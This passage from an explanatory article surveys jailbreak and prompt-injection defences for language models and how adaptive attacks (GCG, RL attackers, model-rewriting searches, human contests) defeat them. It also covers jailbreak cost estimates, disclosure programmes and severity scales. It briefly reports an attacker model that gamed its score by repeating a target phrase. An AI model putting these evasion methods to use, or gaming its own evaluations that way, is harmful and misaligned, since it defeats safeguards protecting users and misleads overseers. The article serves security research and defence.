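Here x is the message's set of numbers, μ is the average set for normal messages, and Σ describes how much the numbers vary and how closely they vary together. Suppose there are two numbers, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. A message with the values (1, 1) has a squared distance of about 1. A message with (1, −1) has a squared distance of 20, although neither value is unusual by itself. The distance helps detect attacks because successful strings tend to leave the layers inconsistent with one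 another.

Given one attack and one normal message, the new defence ranked the attack as more unusual 99% of the time. When Derya and Sunar attacked it with full knowledge of how it worked, their best attack succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computing. This is promising, but they were testing their own defence, and other people may be better at breaking it. Bailey and colleagues have already got past detectors that apply the same distance measure to thousands of raw internal values.

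### Separate classifiers

Developers don't have to retrain the main model to update a classifier that checks messages or replies, but they do have to choose how strict to make it. For Claude Fable 5, which came out in June 2026, Anthropic deliberately blocks some cybersecurity requests that are probably harmless. It calls these a "safety margin", which is larger than for earlier models. People who defend computer systems are among those affected, because Anthropic blocks a large fraction of low-risk requests, including looking for flaws that other tools can already find.

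Derya and Sunar argue that classifiers such as Llama Guard miss gibberish suffixes because they rely on the text's apparent meaning. Ciphers can cause a similar problem. An attacker can also optimise a string against any classifier with public weights, as the *Claudini* project did, and researchers have published stronger automated attacks on classifiers.

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) recommend adding monitors that read the model's hidden reasoning and internal states. A filter may not recognise a harmful answer written in cipher, but the reasoning behind it may still be readable.

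Combining layers of defence helps most when they make different mistakes. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss 1%. But an adaptive attacker looks for messages that get past both, so the real miss rate could be much higher. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still worked against several filters combined.

### Twelve defences that failed

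In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025, accepted for USENIX Security 2026), Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences, most of which were originally reported to keep attackers' success rates near zero. Each attack repeatedly proposes inputs, scores the results and uses the best inputs to improve the next proposals. The researchers did this in four ways: with GCG, with an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning, with a search in which a language model rewrites promising attempts, and with people who wrote attacks by hand in a public competition.

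The table shows the best automated result against each defence. The researchers used different tests for different defences, so the figures don't rank them.

| Defence | How it works | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks parts of the prompt so the model can tell what to trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
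| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to disrupt harmful internal states | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to resist injection | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector | Classifies the input | Over 90% |
| PromptGuard | Classifies the input | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifies the input | 71% |
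| Model Armor | Classifies the input | Over 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops a model repeating a secret key | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Runs the model again with a different request and looks for the same actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

Knowing how a defence works helps an attacker, as the MELON result shows. MELON assumes that an injected instruction will cause the same actions whatever the user asked for. Given a description of the defence, the attacker model quickly wrote injections that only took effect during the user's real task.

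More than 500 people took part in the competition, which had $20,000 in prizes, and they beat all 40 challenges. They tried to make AI agents do something harmful by writing text that the agents would receive from a tool. They could watch an agent's reasoning and actions, then revise the text and try again. A successful attack earned 5,000 points minus one point for each token submitted.

On a subset of the challenges, people succeeded in 100% of the scenarios and the automated search in 69%. The 100% combines the results of hundreds of people, so it doesn't show that a typical participant would beat the search.

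### Why fixed test sets mislead

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as few as 1% of attacks from a fixed set. But developers often design or train defences using published attacks, so a test with similar attacks mostly measures whether a defence handles familiar examples. A real attacker can look at what the defence blocks and write a different attack.

*aiXamine* (2026), a set of automated safety tests, gives a similar picture for whole models. It compares fixed jailbreaks and ciphers with PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps rewriting a request after seeing the replies. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is safer:

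| Model | Fixed jailbreaks | Fixed ciphers | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | 99.5 | 99.9 | 96 |
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 96.8 | 75 |
| Grok 4.1 | 99.1 | 97.1 | 38 |
| Gemini 3 | 94.9 | 96.2 | 20 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99 |

Grok 4.1 looks about as safe as Claude 4.5 on the fixed tests but far less safe under PAIR. Qwen's score of 99 is only limited reassurance, because PAIR is just one adaptive attack, and someone with the model's weights can use other methods, such as fine-tuning. Nasr and colleagues warn developers not to treat resistance to any particular automated attack as the goal.

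Adaptive tests can also mislead. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, the attacker learned to raise its score by repeating the target phrase. This exploited the model's tendency to copy, so the higher score was little evidence about the defence. The researchers checked their successful attacks by hand to rule out such cases.

### Is unlimited computing a fair standard?

Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker has plenty of computing power. They wanted to know whether a defence works at all, and didn't measure how much effort it takes to break. In their view, a defence that a cluster of GPUs can break within 24 hours is far less secure than good encryption, which would take more computing power to break than anyone has.

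That is a harsh standard for a chatbot. Few people who attack one will rent a cluster of GPUs, and a defence that makes an attack cost thousands of dollars would deter nearly all of them. Nasr and colleagues accept part of this argument, describing filters as useful against unsophisticated attackers.

The high cost of an attack protects a model less when attackers can share what they find. If someone spends $10,000 on a universal string and posts it online, everyone else can use it for free until the developer blocks it. Cost also matters less when a single success could do enormous harm. High cost is still an obstacle to attackers, provided the developer can detect an attack and respond quickly.

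### What does a jailbreak cost?

FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, tried to estimate the cost of jailbreaking each of four leading models. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues tested the models with combinations of 67 known jailbreak techniques. Of the 67 techniques, 23 carry the harmful request, for example by presenting it as a missing part of a document. The others add elements such as a persona, a disguise or a follow-up message.

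There are more than 100 million valid combinations, so the researchers tested 1,000 at random and 500 that an experienced attacker had put together. They tried each combination on eight requests in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. If it worked on at least half the requests in an area, they tried it on 24 more from that area. If it again worked on at least half, it went on to a final test of 72 requests. They called a combination a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the final set in any area.

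| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

In the cyber area alone, Grok's price was $24, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Leaving aside a correction for similar jailbreaks, the idea behind these prices is

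expected cost = average cost of testing a combination / share of combinations that work

At Grok's rate of 63 successes in 1,000, an attacker would test about 16 combinations on average to find one that works. Zero successes in 1,000 doesn't prove that no combination works, because there would still be about a 5% chance of that result if 0.3% of combinations worked. The researchers therefore estimate a minimum cost for the two stronger models, and the true cost could be much higher.

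The prices assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than as actual prices. In a check against human labels, the automated judges missed 23.6% of successful attacks but wrongly counted only 2.3% of failures as successes, so the true numbers of jailbreaks are probably higher than reported. Timm and colleagues didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct. FAR.AI also tests models for many developers before release, so it has ties to the industry it is ranking.

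A newer version of a model isn't always safer. Ten expert combinations were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none were on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had a similar or larger number of universal jailbreaks in the other four areas.

The biggest gap is that the researchers left out all attacks that adapt to the target, including GCG. Running such searches for every request would have cost too much, though Timm and colleagues say they can be particularly effective against the most robust models. On 3 August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) mentioned in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* that a universal jailbreak had got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Gleave runs FAR.AI and worked on the leaderboard. The $14,000 figure therefore applies to only one way of searching, and another method may be much easier.

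Timm and colleagues credit the strongest models' results to more than a year of work on layered defences, while Nasr and colleagues found that stacking filters didn't solve the problem. These findings are compatible because layers can stop a huge number of ready-made attacks and still fail against an attacker who studies them. Nasr and colleagues' attackers could see the filters' confidence scores and adapted to the filters, whereas FAR.AI's attack combinations never changed in response to a refusal.

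### Results for newer models

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers models from November 2026. For each model, it estimates the chance that one attempt at a jailbreak gets help with chemical or biological weapons:

| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These rates are consistent with FAR.AI's zeros, because an attack can work once without working on three-quarters of requests. They also show that the newest models can still fail. If attempts were independent, a 1.4% chance per attempt would give an attacker about a 50% chance of at least one success in 50 attempts. In practice, many attempts would fail for the same reason, so the attacker would probably need more than 50 to have that chance.

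Gray Swan also ran a public contest from 16 to 27 November. The share of attempts that broke a model ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Of the 4,508 participants, 1,179 broke at least one model, so most failed despite wanting to succeed.

A model could get a perfect score on tests like these by refusing everything. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index, launched on 1 December, that also measures how well models answer harmless requests. The index combines four public tests with a new one that checks whether models still refuse harmful requests under common attack techniques.

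### How access helps the attacker

Open weights help the attacker most. Someone who downloads a model can compute gradients, fine-tune it and run it without any separate filter, and nobody sees their failed attempts. A company that runs the model itself can add protection around it, and Timm and colleagues note that most do. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is one of the few defences that still work after the model has been downloaded.

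Exposed probabilities and classifier confidence scores let an attacker see progress while the model is still refusing. A company can hide these numbers with little effort, although some honest developers use them.

An attacker with unlimited queries can make up for a low success rate by trying again. A limit of 1,000 messages a day would stretch a full GCG run, with its 256,000 evaluations, to more than eight months. But Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement-learning attacker made only 160 tries per task, which would fit within one day's limit. Attackers can also spread their messages over several accounts or develop most of the attack on another model. A guest on CyberScoop's September 2026 podcast *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* described jailbreaks that people had found on small open models and that also worked on leading ones.

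Rate limits are more useful with monitoring. A long run of refused requests on one topic is suspicious even if each message looks harmless, so a company can investigate the account before an attack succeeds. Anthropic combines this kind of monitoring with access controls, which can let approved security professionals do work that other users can't.

### Reporting and repairing jailbreaks

A company can usually fix a jailbreak once it knows about it, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out, so it needs a way for outsiders to report one. They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to do this. Both pay for reports of jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but researchers must apply to take part and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In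 October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

Non-disclosure agreements have a reasonable purpose, since publishing a working jailbreak before the company has fixed it would help attackers. But they also cover problems that companies have already fixed, and it isn't clear that a researcher may warn another company whose model has the same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose limiting secrecy to a fixed period and setting up an independent organisation to pass reports to every affected company. Software security has used a similar system since 1988.

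Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks on Fable 5 is closer to that system. Anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement, and can tell other affected companies and publish the finding once they have agreed on a date with Anthropic. The programme doesn't pay for reports, which may discourage some of the people best able to find serious problems.

A company that hosts its own model can update the filters for all users at once. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that some methods can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. The model may still be vulnerable to other kinds of attack.

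### How serious is a jailbreak?

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government barred non-citizens from using it because of concerns about its cybersecurity abilities. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were citizens, so it suspended the model for everyone. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that the order followed Amazon's discovery of a jailbreak that let Fable search for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic called the jailbreak "narrow" and said it gave attackers no more help than other public models. The government lifted the restriction on 30 June, after Anthropic worked with it on a new system to detect and block jailbreaks.

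The dispute was partly about severity, and there was no agreed way to measure it. Anthropic soon published a draft scale, which Mitchell (2026) reported on 3 July in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, for information only, to CJS-4, critical. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The rating depends on four things:

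- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or tasks it works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little skill and effort it takes to turn the method into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could find or obtain the method.

Adding the four scores gives a minimum level. Reviewers can raise it, for example if the company has no quick fix, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the rating is CJS-0 whatever the other scores would have been.

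Capability gain depends on what other tools are available at the time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If no other tool could find the flaw then, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would score zero. If Anthropic was right that other public models offered the same help, the jailbreak that led to the Fable 5 restriction might also have been CJS-0, though the government evidently saw more risk in it.

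The scale covers only cybersecurity, so it doesn't apply to most of the leaks that adversarial strings cause. Anthropic explicitly excludes methods that reveal Claude's system prompt, which it already publishes.

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own rating system for jailbreaks. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Ferreira (2026) compares it to CVSS, the standard scoring system for software vulnerabilities. The Forum's system grades jailbreaks by how much capability they add, how widely they apply and how easy they are to deploy. These criteria closely resemble three of Anthropic's four measures.

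A shared scale for rating jailbreaks would let companies and governments discuss them in the same terms, but it wouldn't settle who does the rating. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that companies now rate jailbreaks of their own models and have a reason to play them down. The two want independent experts to be able to hear appeals against those ratings.
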